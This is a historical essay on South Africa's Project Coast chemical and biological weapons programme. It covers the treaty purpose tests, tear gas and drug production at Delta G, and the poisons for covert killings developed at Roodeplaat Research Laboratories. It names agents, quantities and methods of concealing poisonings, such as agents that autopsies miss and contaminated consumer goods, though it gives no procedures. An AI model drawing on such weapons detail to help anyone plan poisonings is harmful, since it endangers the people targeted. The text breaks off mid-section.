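# Project Coast: South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programme, its defensive mandate, and the lessons for AI safety research exemptions

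## The programme, its setting and the treaty rule on defensive work

Project Coast was the code name of South Africa's secret chemical and biological warfare programme, which the South African Defence Force (SADF), the country's military until 1994, ran from 1981 to 1995. Wouter Basson, a military doctor, managed it day to day as Project Officer until early 1993, when Colonel Ben Steyn took over. A small group of senior officers, the Co-ordinating Management Committee, was formally responsible for it. The work was done at front companies that the state secretly owned, funded and directed. Delta G Scientific (Delta G), the chemical company, made tear gas by the ton and large amounts of two street drugs, MDMA (Ecstasy) and the sedative methaqualone. Roodeplaat Research Laboratories (RRL), the biological company, developed poisons, and its scientists testified that they believed these were for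 covert killings. The SADF had cancelled its contracts with both companies by the end of 1993, and the committee formally closed the project in January 1995, after the country's first democratic election. A court later acquitted Basson of all charges.

The programme's managers called it defensive. This mattered because South Africa belonged throughout to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty that bans biological weapons but lets its members do protective work. Project Coast therefore illustrates a defensive mandate, which permits dangerous work because its stated purpose is protection. Exemptions for AI safety research are the same kind of permission. *South Africa’s chemical and biological warfare programme 1981* (Gould, 2005) is the fullest account of the programme. It is a doctoral thesis by a former investigator for the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), the body that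 examined apartheid-era abuses. Gould concludes that the biological work violated the BWC. In her view, the treaty did not stop the programme but influenced how it was structured, because the managers arranged the work to escape detection.

### The political setting

P.W. Botha became Minister of Defence in 1966 and prime minister in 1978. In 1970 a commission of inquiry reported that South Africa faced a "total onslaught" from beyond its borders. Under Botha, the government adopted a doctrine in response that it called "total strategy". It borrowed from the French general André Beaufre and called for directing every arm of the state, economic and psychological as well as military, against a single enemy. Botha defined that enemy broadly. In the preface to his 1973 defence White Paper, he listed "exaggerated humanism" and "one-man-one-vote" among the ideologies at work against the country.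 The doctrine mainly aimed to preserve white self-determination, which was not open to negotiation. The government therefore regarded itself as at war with most of its own population, and "defence" came to include suppressing political opposition at home.

It is unclear how much the leadership believed in the onslaught. *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002), a study published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), quotes General H.D.E.V. du Toit, the chief of military intelligence in the mid-1970s, as saying that he never thought an attack from the north was feasible. He added that nobody in the military read, spoke or studied Russian.

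South Africa was, however, fighting a real war to the north, in Angola. Portugal gave up its African colonies after a coup in Lisbon in April 1974, and South African troops invaded Angola in 1975. The SADF then armed and organised the rebel movement UNITA against the Angolan government, which had Soviet weapons and Cuban soldiers, and fought several conventional battles there between 1980 and 1988. South African commanders said they feared a chemical attack by the Cubans, and this fear became the official reason for the programme. Gould and Folb found no reliable evidence that South African or UNITA troops ever faced such an attack.

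The other reason was crowd control. In June 1976 police opened fire on school pupils in Soweto, a black township outside Johannesburg, who were protesting against compulsory Afrikaans in lessons. General Constand Viljoen, who headed the SADF when Project Coast began, told Gould that the killings had damaged the country's foreign relations and made the military interested in agents that the police might use instead of live ammunition. General Lothar Neethling, the former head of police forensics, told the TRC that in 1976 the police "had nothing apart from guns". Gould disputes this. A South African chemical company had been making CS, the common tear gas, since the early 1960s, and the police had stocks of it when they chose to shoot. So the lack of an alternative to bullets cannot fully explain the new chemical programme.

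Gould, drawing on an interview with the military analyst Willem Steenkamp, dates the loss of civilian control over the military to 1973 and thinks a project like Coast would have been harder to launch before then. Until that year a civilian official, the Defence Secretary, had to approve everything the military acquired, and he had the same authority as the head of the Defence Force. The government then replaced his post with that of Comptroller General, a military position ranked just below the Chief of the Defence Force, so the person checking the military's spending now answered to the military. In October 1980 General Magnus Malan, a close ally of Botha and until then Chief of the Defence Force, became Minister of Defence, the political post to which the military reported.

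South Africa also had a chemical industry and trained scientists. It had made mustard gas for the Allies during the Second World War, though Gould and Folb found no sign that it continued to produce lethal agents afterwards. It began a nuclear weapons programme in 1974, and by the time the United Nations imposed a mandatory arms embargo in November 1977, its domestic arms industry could produce, or was learning to produce, a wide range of weapons. Gould argues that these resources made a chemical and biological programme easier to start, because importing all the expertise and equipment might have been too expensive and politically difficult.

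Neighbouring Rhodesia also provided a precedent. Its security forces used poisons against guerrillas in the late 1970s, and if their own records are correct, at least 900 people died, including civilians. Many former members later joined the South African police and military. Gould thinks they probably brought stories of the poisonings with them, but she found no link to Project Coast itself. The only trace of a South African connection is a line in a 1977 Rhodesian report about ingredients due to arrive from South Africa.

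### What the treaties allowed

The oldest of the relevant treaties, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological methods in war. South Africa joined it in 1930. The Protocol does not ban making or storing such weapons, and many members reserved the right to retaliate in kind. It was also doubtful whether the Protocol applied within a country's own borders. In 1977 J.P. de Villiers, a chemist at the state research council, wrote a chapter on chemical and biological warfare for an SADF manual. According to Gould and Folb, he wrote that the Protocol did not forbid using chemical agents inside a country's own borders, so South Africa could use them in an internal war without breaking it.

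The BWC, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, goes much further. In Article I its members undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". Prophylactic work prevents disease, for instance by vaccination, and protective work includes masks, detectors and decontamination. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no exception for protection. A laboratory may therefore be able to justify a culture of dangerous bacteria as protective, but not a device designed to poison someone with it. The article does not list research among the forbidden activities, so the legal status of the earliest stage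 of a weapons programme is unclear.

A rule of this kind is a purpose test, which allows or forbids an activity according to its purpose rather than what is physically done. Treaty lawyers call it the general purpose criterion. It lets medicine use organisms that could also serve as weapons, and it covers agents that nobody has yet discovered or made. A list of forbidden organisms would do neither, although it would be simpler to enforce.

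The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) applies the same test to chemicals. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement such as domestic riot control. The treaty defines riot control agents as chemicals outside its control lists that quickly irritate the senses or disable people, with effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Members may keep these agents for their police, but they must declare which ones they hold and may not use them "as a method of warfare". A tear gas grenade that riot police can lawfully use in Johannesburg can therefore be unlawful for infantry to use in Angola.

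South Africa signed the CWC in January 1993, but the treaty came into force only in April 1997, more than two years after Project Coast had closed. For most of the programme's life, no treaty in force barred South Africa from manufacturing chemical weapons, but the BWC had bound it since 1975. Under the treaties of the time, RRL's work on germs and toxins therefore needed a protective purpose to be lawful, while Delta G's production did not.

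### Why purpose does not show at the bench

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a vaccine works. Its staff grow the bacterium that causes the disease, expose vaccinated and unvaccinated animals to it, and count the survivors in each group. A second laboratory wants to know whether its culture of the same bacterium is deadly enough to use as a weapon, so its staff expose the same kind of animal. The vaccine trial has already answered their question, because its unvaccinated animals show what the bacterium does to an unprotected victim. A visitor could watch both laboratories for a week and see the same flasks, cages and safety cabinets. Even the technicians might not know the purpose of their work if nobody had told them who ordered it.

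The difference depends on whether a vaccine project exists, who pays, who reads the results, and who collects the culture afterwards. The evidence is in contracts, budgets and delivery records, and the government that runs the laboratory usually controls all of them. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz, whom Gould cites, argues that a state can easily hide a military programme inside an apparently civilian company because biotechnology has both civil and military uses. Gould considers RRL an example.

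The treaty's reference to quantities helps somewhat, since a government would struggle to explain tons of a lethal culture as vaccine research. It works best against a state that is building an arsenal. Killing one person takes very little material, and a laboratory can hold that much for ordinary reasons. Gould and Folb found no evidence that RRL produced or stockpiled large quantities of any agent, so an inspector measuring volumes there might well have found nothing to object to.

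The BWC has no international inspectors with the right to visit laboratories. A member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 1986 members agreed to exchange yearly confidence-building declarations about their laboratories, but nobody verifies them. Negotiations on a protocol with inspections collapsed in 2001. The CWC does have inspectors, employed since 1997 by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.

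### Chronology

The dates below follow Gould and Gould and Folb.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1972 | South Africa signs the BWC; it ratifies in November 1975 |
| 1973 | The government abolishes the civilian post of Defence Secretary |
| June 1976 | Police shoot protesting pupils in Soweto |
| November 1977 | The UN Security Council imposes a mandatory arms embargo |
| August 1981 | Viljoen allocates money for a feasibility study |
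| Late 1981 | Malan approves Project Coast |
| 1982 | The establishment phase begins, and with it the setting up of the front companies |
| 1988 | Training of troops in chemical defence begins |
| April 1990 to September 1991 | The SADF privatises Delta G and RRL |
| 1992 | The project takes the new code name Jota |
| January 1993 | South Africa signs the CWC; the SADF reports dumping its drugs and chemical agents at sea |
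| End of 1993 | The SADF's contracts with the two companies are at an end |
| 9 January 1995 | The Co-ordinating Management Committee formally closes the project |
| January 1997 | Police arrest Basson |
| June and July 1998 | The TRC holds public hearings on the programme |
| October 1999 to April 2002 | Basson stands trial and is acquitted |

Writers give different end dates for Project Coast because they count different events. The official list of the project's phases places the cancellation of all research contracts in the privatisation phase of 1990 and 1991. This is too early for an end date, because Gould records that Delta G made almost a ton of MDMA after its privatisation and continued to prepare a tear gas called CR for use in munitions. Some tables give 1992 because the project was renamed Jota that year, although it continued. Other writers give 1993, counting the end of the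 contracts and the reported destruction of the stocks. The committee formally closed the project at a meeting in January 1995.

Gould and Folb's chronology wrongly names "Minister of Defence, Gen. Constand Viljoen" as the man who approved Project Coast in 1981. Viljoen was Chief of the Defence Force. The minister was Malan, who held the office from October 1980 to August 1991, and their own chart of the command structure shows both men in the correct posts. They may have confused two decisions made that year, Viljoen's to fund the study and Malan's to approve the programme. The error matters because it attributes a minister's decision to a general. They also date Botha's appointment as Minister of Defence to 1968, two years too late.

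### The evidence and its gaps

Most of the evidence came to light after Basson's arrest in January 1997 on suspicion of dealing in Ecstasy, when trunks of project documents were found at the home of one of his associates. The National Intelligence Agency seized them and gave the TRC access. Together with papers from General Daniel Knobel, the Surgeon General from 1988 to 1997, they make up most of a public collection of 144 documents. The TRC heard scientists, company directors, Knobel and, on the last day, Basson. At the criminal trial, 153 witnesses testified for the prosecution, and a forensic auditor presented an 800-page report on the money. Gould conducted over 50 interviews between 1997 and 2003 and had the people she interviewed check her notes. The largest gap is that no public document from 1981 explains why the programme was started. The surviving explanations date from 1990 or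 later, and Basson wrote most of them. The committee's minutes are short and record what its members wanted recorded. The published set of RRL's research reports is incomplete, and the government kept technical and diplomatic papers out of the TRC's hearing. The project was supposed to transfer its technical data to optical disks, but Gould could not establish what the disks contain or how many copies exist.

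Some witnesses hoped for amnesty and others feared for their careers, so they had reasons to slant their accounts. Gould writes that the scientists' recollections were influenced by a wish to be seen in a particular way. She checked them against one another and against the documents. Her thesis and the UNIDIR study share an author and much of their material, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Stephen Burgess and Helen Purkitt, in a 2001 study for the US Air Force Academy, called the biological programme sophisticated, whereas Gould and Folb considered the science pedestrian. Gould objects that Burgess and Purkitt relied on a book by the journalist Tom Mangold, who claimed that the programme's scientists had worked on the Ebola and Marburg viruses. Every scientist she interviewed denied any work on viruses at RRL, and none of the available documents mentions it.

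## Tear gas and incapacitating agents at Delta G Scientific

By weight, most of what Project Coast made was tear gas. After the Soweto shootings of 1976, General Neethling travelled to Germany, Britain, Israel and the United States to look for ways to control crowds. A study group of police officers, soldiers and officials from Armscor, the state arms corporation, discussed alternatives to the existing gas. Delta G took up the search in 1982, with about 25 staff and a laboratory at the headquarters of the SADF's Special Forces, where it made small amounts of CR, an irritant five to ten times as potent as CS. After two accidents and a fire, the company moved in 1985 to a purpose-built factory at Midrand, between Pretoria and Johannesburg. NTI's *South Africa Chemical Overview*, a country profile by an American arms-control organisation, puts the factory's cost at about 30 million rand.

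Most of the figures for Delta G's output come from two of its staff. Hennie Jordaan, a senior organic chemist, gave Gould and Folb a list of the military products. Gerald Cadwell, who scaled products up from laboratory to factory, gave his own estimate for CR.

| Agent | What it is | Amount made at Delta G | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR | Strong tear gas | About 20 tons, or 24 | Jordaan and Basson; Cadwell |
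| CS | Ordinary tear gas | About 1 ton | Jordaan |
| Methaqualone | Sedative, sold as Mandrax | About 1 ton | Jordaan |
| MDMA | Ecstasy | Just under 1 ton | Jordaan |
| BZ | Drug that causes delirium | 1 kilogram | Delta G's scientists |

The price of the CR gives some support to Cadwell's higher figure. Gould and Folb report that Armscor paid 7.1 million rand for it at 300 rand a ton, which would mean more than 23,000 tons. The price was probably 300 rand a kilogram, which would mean almost 24 tons. Basson reported in 1989 that the army and the police had used 10 tons to make weapons. Swartklip Products, a state-owned munitions maker, filled them.

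### The official reason

The SADF's leaders presented the new agents as a humane alternative to gunfire, but the police already had CS in 1976, and Swartklip was putting it into munitions before Delta G existed. Viljoen also told the press that the SADF had wanted something to calm a crowd, but CR is a stronger irritant than CS. General Jannie Geldenhuys, who succeeded Viljoen as Chief of the Defence Force in 1985, told Gould and Folb that he was surprised to hear this. None of the former chiefs Gould interviewed could explain convincingly why the programme had concentrated on tear gas, street drugs and assassination weapons.

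The official account makes some sense. Gould and Folb record a claim that CR was both more potent and less toxic than CS, and a more painful but less lethal gas could save lives if the police fired it instead of bullets. In 1976, however, CR would have helped only if the police had tried CS and found it too weak.

Basson gave the generals a different reason in an October 1990 briefing. He said that the SADF accepted chemical warfare "on a proactive basis to ensure the survival of the state", and gave the suppression of revolutionary violence as an example. He also claimed that the United States and the Soviet Union had shifted from lethal to non-lethal agents in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Gould and Folb point out that the Pentagon was asking Congress for money to build new nerve gas weapons during that period, and that American work on incapacitating agents went back to the 1950s.

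### Use on civilians

The army and the police used CR on civilians without revealing that the gas had changed. General R. Badenhorst, who controlled the army's stocks in 1986 and 1987, said that soldiers on township patrols routinely carried it then. Neethling told the TRC that he knew of two occasions when the police had used it, but he could not say when or where. No public record shows how often either force used CR.

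Anti-apartheid activists recalled that the tear gas became stronger in the 1980s. Folb, a pharmacologist, noticed a change at the time. Between 1985 and 1987 he wrote to Neethling and the Minister of Health, saying that the gas was harming innocent people and that, judging by its clinical effects, the security forces were using more than one kind. He asked what the gas was, and neither man replied. Doctors therefore had to treat patients without knowing what the patients had inhaled.

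An SADF document of July 1992 gives a reason for the secrecy: if details of the new weapons leaked, the organisers of unrest would make propaganda against them and develop countermeasures. The SADF was therefore keeping the secret from South African protesters as well as from foreign enemies.

### The street drugs and BZ

Officially, methaqualone and MDMA were also meant for crowd control. Interest in street drugs dates from at least 1983, when the Commissioner of Police, the Surgeon General and the Minister of Law and Order told Neethling to help Basson. Neethling gave him more than 20,000 confiscated Mandrax tablets, along with LSD and cannabis. Delta G worked on cannabis for six years without producing anything the army could use. It had made a ton of methaqualone by 1988, and it made nearly all its MDMA between February 1992 and January 1993.

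There is little evidence that methaqualone or MDMA would have worked on a crowd. Knobel said that the project had tested methaqualone in munitions and stopped production in 1988 because the results were disappointing, but no other source confirms this. Gould and Folb found no document showing research into MDMA's effect on crowds. Johan Koekemoer, the chemist who made it, told the TRC that he had never seen it mentioned as a crowd control agent in the British or American literature. He was worried enough to ask Neethling whether making it was practical and legal. Knobel confirmed the order in writing in July 1992 and gave Delta G's managing director, Philip Mijburgh, provisional immunity from prosecution. Koekemoer said that production had begun five months earlier. The TRC concluded that there was no scientific basis for regarding MDMA as a safe or sensible means of crowd control.

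At least some of Delta G's MDMA also went into capsules, which make little sense for this purpose. Steven Beukes, a pharmacist doing his military service, estimated that he filled about a million capsules on Basson's orders, and testified that he also made Mandrax tablets for him. Basson's lawyers said the tablets were placebos that Special Forces would use to infiltrate the drug and arms routes of the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement. Danie Phaal, a covert operator, testified that Basson had offered him 100,000 Mandrax tablets in 1992 to sell for his own profit. Judge Willie Hartzenberg found Phaal unreliable and acquitted Basson on that charge.

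Gould and Folb also raise the possibility that the military wanted to weaken communities by spreading addictive drugs. De Villiers, the chemist who had written the SADF's chapter on chemical warfare, claimed in 1982 that supplying drugs to American troops in Vietnam was the most successful chemical warfare in history. His remark shows that the idea was in circulation, but nobody has linked it to an order to make the drugs, and their purpose remains unknown.

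It is unclear how much BZ the SADF had. Delta G's scientists said they made one kilogram in 1985 and never went further. Official papers from January 1993 describe a thousand kilograms of a BZ variant made in South Africa. Basson testified that he bought several tons abroad and that the project used most of it to develop weapons. Gould and Folb found no record of payment and note that four tons would equal the world's entire production. Hartzenberg nevertheless accepted Basson's account and found that the project had built prototype weapons containing methaqualone and BZ. Jordaan insisted that no agent except CR had reached that stage. NTI mentions only small quantities of narcotics at Delta G, which cannot be reconciled with Jordaan's figures.

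### The ban on lethal agents

In October 1990 the Defence Command Council, made up of the SADF's senior commanders, approved research and weaponisation of CR, BZ, MDMA and a derivative of methaqualone. In a briefing the same year, Basson told F.W. de Klerk, president since 1989, that the chemical programme concentrated on irritants and incapacitants, and that the Geneva Protocol did not prohibit these. Most authorities read the Protocol differently. De Klerk prohibited work on lethal agents but allowed the work on tear gas and incapacitants to continue.

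Gould and Folb date his order to March 1991 in their chronology but to 1990 in their main text, so it is uncertain whether the president or the council decided first. Either way, the order did not restrict any of the council's four agents. It may also have stopped very little other work at Delta G, because according to NTI, Basson said that research on lethal agents for conventional weapons had already ended by 1986 or 1987.

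The project's managers then treated the ban as authorisation. In January 1993 Knobel and Ben Steyn told the president that, in line with his guidelines, research and production had continued only on irritants and incapacitants. They listed the same four agents but admitted that the CWC would prohibit the BZ variant. Hartzenberg also found that after the new president arrived, the project decided to speed up the weaponisation of incapacitants. The project's budget for July 1992 to March 1993 was 9.8 million rand, including 1.5 million for offensive chemical research and 3 million for raw materials and agents.

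Even research on a permitted irritant could produce a dangerous compound. Jordaan said that one of Delta G's contracts after 1991 was for chemical relatives of CR, and that one of these caused severe skin blisters. He was sure the company had never made it in large amounts.

A ban that covers only part of a field gives people a reason to move their work into the rest of it. Once lethal agents were off limits, the project's managers could keep their programme going by describing what they made as non-lethal, and apparently nobody required them to show that a sedative or a party drug would control a crowd. This explanation fits the MDMA well, since Delta G made it after the order. It fits the CR less well because, by Cadwell's account, Delta G had finished making it by early 1987, and demand from the police and the army is enough to explain its production.

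The distinction was older than De Klerk's order. Knobel told the TRC that the project had ruled out "classical lethal chemical weapons" but could consider incapacitating and irritating agents. This is inconsistent with his written statement in 1993 that the early products included lethal agents.

### The Mozambique allegation

On 16 January 1992 between 300 and 400 Mozambican government soldiers were advancing near the South African border, against the rebel movement Renamo, which the South African military had supported. After an explosion overhead released dark smoke, many of them became hot, thirsty, weak and confused. Four bodies reached the capital, Maputo, where the military hospital admitted 28 men. Another 38 were missing. Mozambique suspected a chemical attack, and four teams investigated:

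- The South African team, under the military scientist Brian Davey, found too little evidence of a chemical attack.
- J.P. Thompson, for Britain, concluded that an agent such as BZ might have caused the symptoms.
- Two Swedish scientists thought phosphorus from an ordinary smoke munition more likely.
- A United Nations team, which included Thompson and one of the Swedes, reported that the symptoms were consistent with a BZ-like agent and severe heat stress. It could not decide between them.

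None of the teams could be sure of finding the site, and they had no reliable samples. The bodies had decomposed in a mortuary without refrigeration. One member of the UN team blamed dehydration, but a Mozambican lieutenant said the troops had not been short of water. The South African team had an obvious conflict of interest. Davey wrote in his report that the country might need to "convincingly prove that we are not involved".

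Intelligence gathered for a government inquiry later in 1992 described the incident as a "practical training session" by members of the SADF, including Basson. Gould and Folb could not verify this independently and left the case open in 2002. NTI less cautiously calls it an SADF field test that killed at least five soldiers, but acknowledges on the same page that no definitive evidence of South African chemical attacks has surfaced.

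The allegation is less plausible if Jordaan was right that only CR reached the weapons stage, because the SADF would then probably have had no BZ weapon to test. If Basson told the truth in court, it had at least prototypes. The foreign investigators could not weigh either account because they did not know that South Africa had an offensive chemical programme. The South African team was better informed. Jan Lourens, who assembled its field group, had overseen the construction of Delta G's factory.

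### What the law allows the police

There was arguably nothing wrong with treating non-lethal agents separately. Even the CWC would have allowed South Africa to make CR for its police, and the duty to declare its stocks did not begin until 1997. A ban on all irritants would also have taken away an alternative to bullets. These are good reasons for allowing the police to have CR, but they do not excuse hiding its identity from the doctors who treated the injured.

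Riot control does not justify the rest of the programme. BZ and MDMA do not count as riot control agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention because their effects last too long, and even CR, a tear gas, may not be used in war. Swartklip filled 1,373 long-range rounds with CR. Geldenhuys said these might have been for crowds, but Gould and Folb find them hard to explain even for a conventional war. An army ammunition officer testified that no unit ever received the rounds. Rudolf Louw, an Armscor programme manager, testified that former colleagues had told him troops had used other CR munitions in Angola, against his instructions.

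The SADF also planned to conceal its CR, which the treaty would have required it to declare. De Klerk's order, as Gould and Folb describe it, set no comparable limits on how long an agent's effects could last or who could use it, and did not forbid keeping the agent secret.

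## Poisons for assassination at Roodeplaat Research Laboratories

Knobel always said that RRL's work on germs and toxins had the protective purpose that the BWC required. In 1994 he told President Nelson Mandela that the SADF had considered biological weapons too hard to control and morally unacceptable, and so had studied only the threat and the countermeasures. In 1998 he told the TRC that nobody had ever considered turning the organisms and toxins into weapons. Basson had similarly told De Klerk in 1990 that the project kept producing new organisms to develop prevention and treatment. De Klerk's ban on lethal agents did not curb RRL's work.

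RRL's staff and files contradict this account. Gould and Folb conclude that one of the laboratory's main tasks was to develop lethal agents that nobody could trace after death.

### From animal tests to poisons

In 1982 Daan Goosen, a veterinarian, ran an animal research centre attached to a Pretoria hospital. Scientists from Delta G asked him for advice on testing "household chemicals" on animals, a description Gould and Folb regard as a cover story. Later that year he met Basson while presenting research on treating injuries. By early 1983 the two men were writing reports together on biological agents and on the threat of a chemical attack.

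In mid-1983 Goosen was asked to help set up a military site for testing chemicals on animals. It was originally meant only to evaluate outside products, mainly from Delta G, but it grew into a full biological research and development centre. RRL started in a few offices in a shopping centre north of Pretoria and then bought 350 hectares near the Roodeplaat Dam. To avoid attention, it built the animal centre before the laboratories, which were fully operational from 1985. According to one director, 11 graduates and 20 technicians worked there in six departments. To outsiders, RRL appeared to be a private contract laboratory.

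Roodeplaat may have been intended from the start as more than a testing site. Goosen testified that he knew the company he was to head would develop biological weapons. He also said that in 1983 Basson had asked him for a mamba and its venom, to kill an enemy of the state and make the death look like a snakebite. Basson said he had used the venom for research on peptides. The court acquitted him of conspiring to murder Roland Hunter, a conscript who had passed SADF information to the ANC. By Goosen's account, he had handed over the snake months before anyone identified Hunter as an informer. According to Gould and Folb, the court based this ruling on the dates, so it did not settle whether Basson and Goosen had discussed a killing.

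Wynand Swanepoel, a dentist from Special Forces, replaced Goosen as managing director in 1986. RRL's running costs rose from about 3 million rand in 1987/88 to 11 million in 1988/89. In 1987 its managers discussed a new facility to make bacteria and toxins, including anthrax and botulinum, on a larger scale. Mike Odendaal, who headed microbiology, said Swanepoel gave up the plan in 1989 for lack of money. Gould and Folb report that the project had spent 200,000 rand on plans for a larger plant by mid-1993, so the idea may have outlived that decision. Nobody built the plant, but by 1989 RRL was supplying poisons to police officers and covert operators.

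### Evidence of an offensive purpose

Goosen testified about 203 project files from the trunks seized in 1997. By his count, 177 concerned biological weapons and 26 were commercial. Only 34 of the 177, about one in five, dealt with antidotes or treatment, and three of those were final reports. Goosen had expected 76, so the surviving files may understate the protective work. He also classified the files himself, and RRL had dismissed him.

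The content of the reports is stronger evidence than their number. RRL's researchers repeatedly looked for substances that a pathologist would miss. In a report on a group of veterinary drugs, they wrote that RRL was "investigating the substances for clandestine use" and cited the lack of any trace as an advantage. Goosen said the goal was a poison that no autopsy would reveal or, failing that, one that nobody could link to RRL or the military.

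A defensive laboratory also has a reason to study poisons that are hard to detect, because doctors struggle to treat what they cannot identify. But its staff would try to develop a test for such poisons, whereas RRL's researchers regarded the lack of one as a benefit.

Other experiments tested whether poisons remained potent in ordinary consumer goods. Klaus Psotta, a chemist who did some of this work, testified that in the political climate of the time he could hardly imagine any purpose except use against enemies of the state. Basson's advocate, Jaap Cilliers, said the purpose was to protect important people, and that chemists had to make a poison before they could develop a defence against it. This could plausibly explain some of the experiments, since a bodyguard would want to know which goods an assassin could contaminate. Psotta conceded that nobody had asked him to prepare the poison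 specifically for use. He also agreed that such an expensive laboratory would have made no sense just for poisoning individuals. André Immelman, RRL's head of research, thought the same research might lead to a new treatment for pesticide poisoning.

In a secret paper of November 1989, Basson wrote that biological research "focuses on offensive, epidemic agents". This contradicts Knobel, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Basson was arguing for privatising the front companies, and Gould and Folb think he exaggerated the programme's offensive side in doing so. The evidence of poisons meant for individuals is much stronger than the evidence of a plan to start epidemics.

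### The Verkope list

Protecting important people does not explain why RRL contaminated goods and then gave them to the police. The evidence for this is a list that Immelman compiled between March and October 1989, which came from the same trunks and was headed *Verkope*, Afrikaans for "sales".

The list has about 50 entries. About 20 are ordinary consumer goods that RRL had already contaminated, and a similar number are chemical poisons and drugs. The rest are mostly bacteria, needles and syringes. The list looks more like a record of what Immelman had handed over, which is how he described it in court, than a list of poisons for sale, which is what Gould and Folb call it. Only four entries have a price, and the first column gives a date of delivery.

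Immelman testified that he gave the items to people Basson had introduced to him. The recipients included police officers, a psychologist and a doctor linked to the Civil Co-operation Bureau (CCB), a covert unit of Special Forces. According to Gould and Folb, the CCB's main task was to murder people the government considered a threat.

Basson gave the court another explanation, saying that the Chief of the SADF had told him to help the Security Police with a problem concerning incapacitants. He said he had therefore introduced three of their members, whom he knew as Chris, Gert and Manie, to Immelman. He claimed that he had not known what Immelman gave them or why, and that he had first seen the list at his bail application. He said the items against his own name were for personal research or for training. According to his testimony, he had lectured to soldiers who gathered intelligence abroad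 and had shown them the danger by feeding poisoned food and drink to laboratory animals. When the prosecutor pointed out that every product on the list was highly toxic, Basson replied that in small amounts they were also incapacitants.

Basson offered the lecture as an explanation only for the items listed against his own name. It does not explain why Immelman gave poisons to police officers. Contaminated food would make sense in such a lecture, and a soldier working undercover might well need the warning, but demonstrating poisoned food hardly requires repeated deliveries of live cholera bacteria.

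Gould and Folb report no separate finding by the court on the list. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *South Africans divided over apartheid-era case*, Judge Hartzenberg accepted Basson's version of events and ruled that the state had failed to prove its case. Basson was the only defence witness. The acquittal means the prosecution did not prove he was responsible for the deliveries, not that they never took place. Basson himself did not deny sending the police to Immelman.

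The BWC did not cover most of the chemical poisons on the list. But its ban on equipment for hostile use would have made it very hard to defend goods that RRL had contaminated with bacteria or toxins for a covert operator.

### A vaccine and a contraceptive

Some of RRL's projects had a believable civilian purpose. Adriaan Botha, a microbiologist there, worked on cloning the gene for a toxin of the bacterium *Clostridium perfringens*. He told Gould and Folb he intended to develop a vaccine, but he knew the same work could make the toxin much easier to produce. Goosen and Basson had discussed this bacterium as a possible weapon before RRL existed. Basson might therefore have wanted the toxin, but the discussion does not show that he ordered Botha's project for that reason.

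The fertility research was much larger. Schalk van Rensburg, the director who oversaw it, told the TRC that studies of fertility and fertility control made up 18 percent of RRL's projects. The documents show that RRL registered several projects to develop a vaccine against pregnancy, but the vaccine's purpose is known only from conflicting testimony.

- Goosen, whose personal project it was, said that he and Basson had discussed giving the vaccine to black South African women without their knowledge.
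- Van Rensburg confirmed this intention. He also said that Basson had originally told him the contraceptive was for women soldiers in UNITA, an explanation he had doubted.
- Riana Bornman, the chief researcher, denied knowing of any such intention, or even that the project was military.

These accounts can all be true. Basson could have told Goosen one purpose and van Rensburg another, while Bornman could have done ordinary reproductive research without knowing of either. Goosen's testimony carries some weight because it incriminated him, but he was describing a conversation, and Gould and Folb cite no written order. Van Rensburg also knew that the World Health Organization was supporting contraceptive research and thought the project might make money for RRL, but neither fact would have protected women who were given the vaccine without their consent.

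RRL never produced the vaccine. In 1998 newspapers falsely reported that it had made one that worked only on black women. Goosen had described a plan to choose who would receive the vaccine, which did not require a product that affected only one race.

### The scientists' reasons

Goosen said he and his colleagues agreed early on that when somebody requested a substance, they would ask only about the circumstances in which it would be used, not about the target. He said he discussed this with Basson and with both Surgeons General, Nicol Nieuwoudt and Knobel, and that all of them agreed to apply a strict need-to-know rule, under which each person learned only what their own task required. The scientists could therefore supply a poison without knowing whom it was meant to kill.

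The staff still worried about who the victims would be. Goosen said he asked Basson for reassurance that they were "legitimate targets", meaning people who threatened the security of the state. Basson denied that anyone had ever asked him to supply toxins. Goosen also recalled informal talk about killing ANC leaders and communists, including Mandela and Joe Slovo, the leader of the South African Communist Party. Someone suggested that Mandela's release from prison would be less of a problem if he developed cancer first. This talk shows how broadly the staff understood the word "legitimate", though it does not prove a plan to kill either man.

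This justification depended on the targets being legitimate, but the scientists had agreed not to learn who the targets were. Only the people who ordered the poisons could judge whether a target was legitimate, and the scientists had no way to check whether they did.

Van Rensburg's defence was that he believed he controlled the fertility research and that the military could not misuse it soon, because he expected no useful result for at least ten years. Other scientists told Gould and Folb that they would not have given the military certain parts of their work for offensive use. Scientists can withhold a result for a time, but RRL depended on the SADF for most of its income, and Basson could veto any project. The scientists had even less control over finished products, because Immelman gave poisons to outsiders himself.

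Immelman said he began to doubt the legitimacy of the work some time after the mid-1980s. Basson assured him that the State Security Council had approved every project, and Immelman accepted this, although he did not know what the council was. He gradually realised that people were probably using his toxins to kill, and said he became resigned to it. Psotta did not object in principle to using poison against "the enemy".

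RRL had an ethics committee, but its task was to decide whether experiments justified the use of animals, and it had no authority to ask what the poisons were for. Van Rensburg, who chaired it, learned something of the secret projects by reviewing his colleagues' proposals, but he told the TRC that he could not enter the laboratory where they carried out the experiments.

Fear and self-interest also kept people at work. One scientist said Basson had warned him that leaving the company or speaking out could endanger his life. The TRC found that the programme had attracted scientists by appealing to their patriotism and offering generous pay and facilities, and had then intimidated them. The scientists knew more about each other's work than some of them later suggested. Some did not know what a colleague in the next room was doing, but most talked to one another and had at least a general idea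 of the work.

### Alleged and documented poisonings

A poisoning by the security forces is not by itself evidence of RRL's involvement. In 1981, before the laboratory existed, doctors diagnosed thallium poisoning in Siphiwo Mtimkulu, who had just left police detention. He sued the police and then disappeared. Gould and Folb name 18 agents from the Verkope list and found no information about any use of 14 of them.

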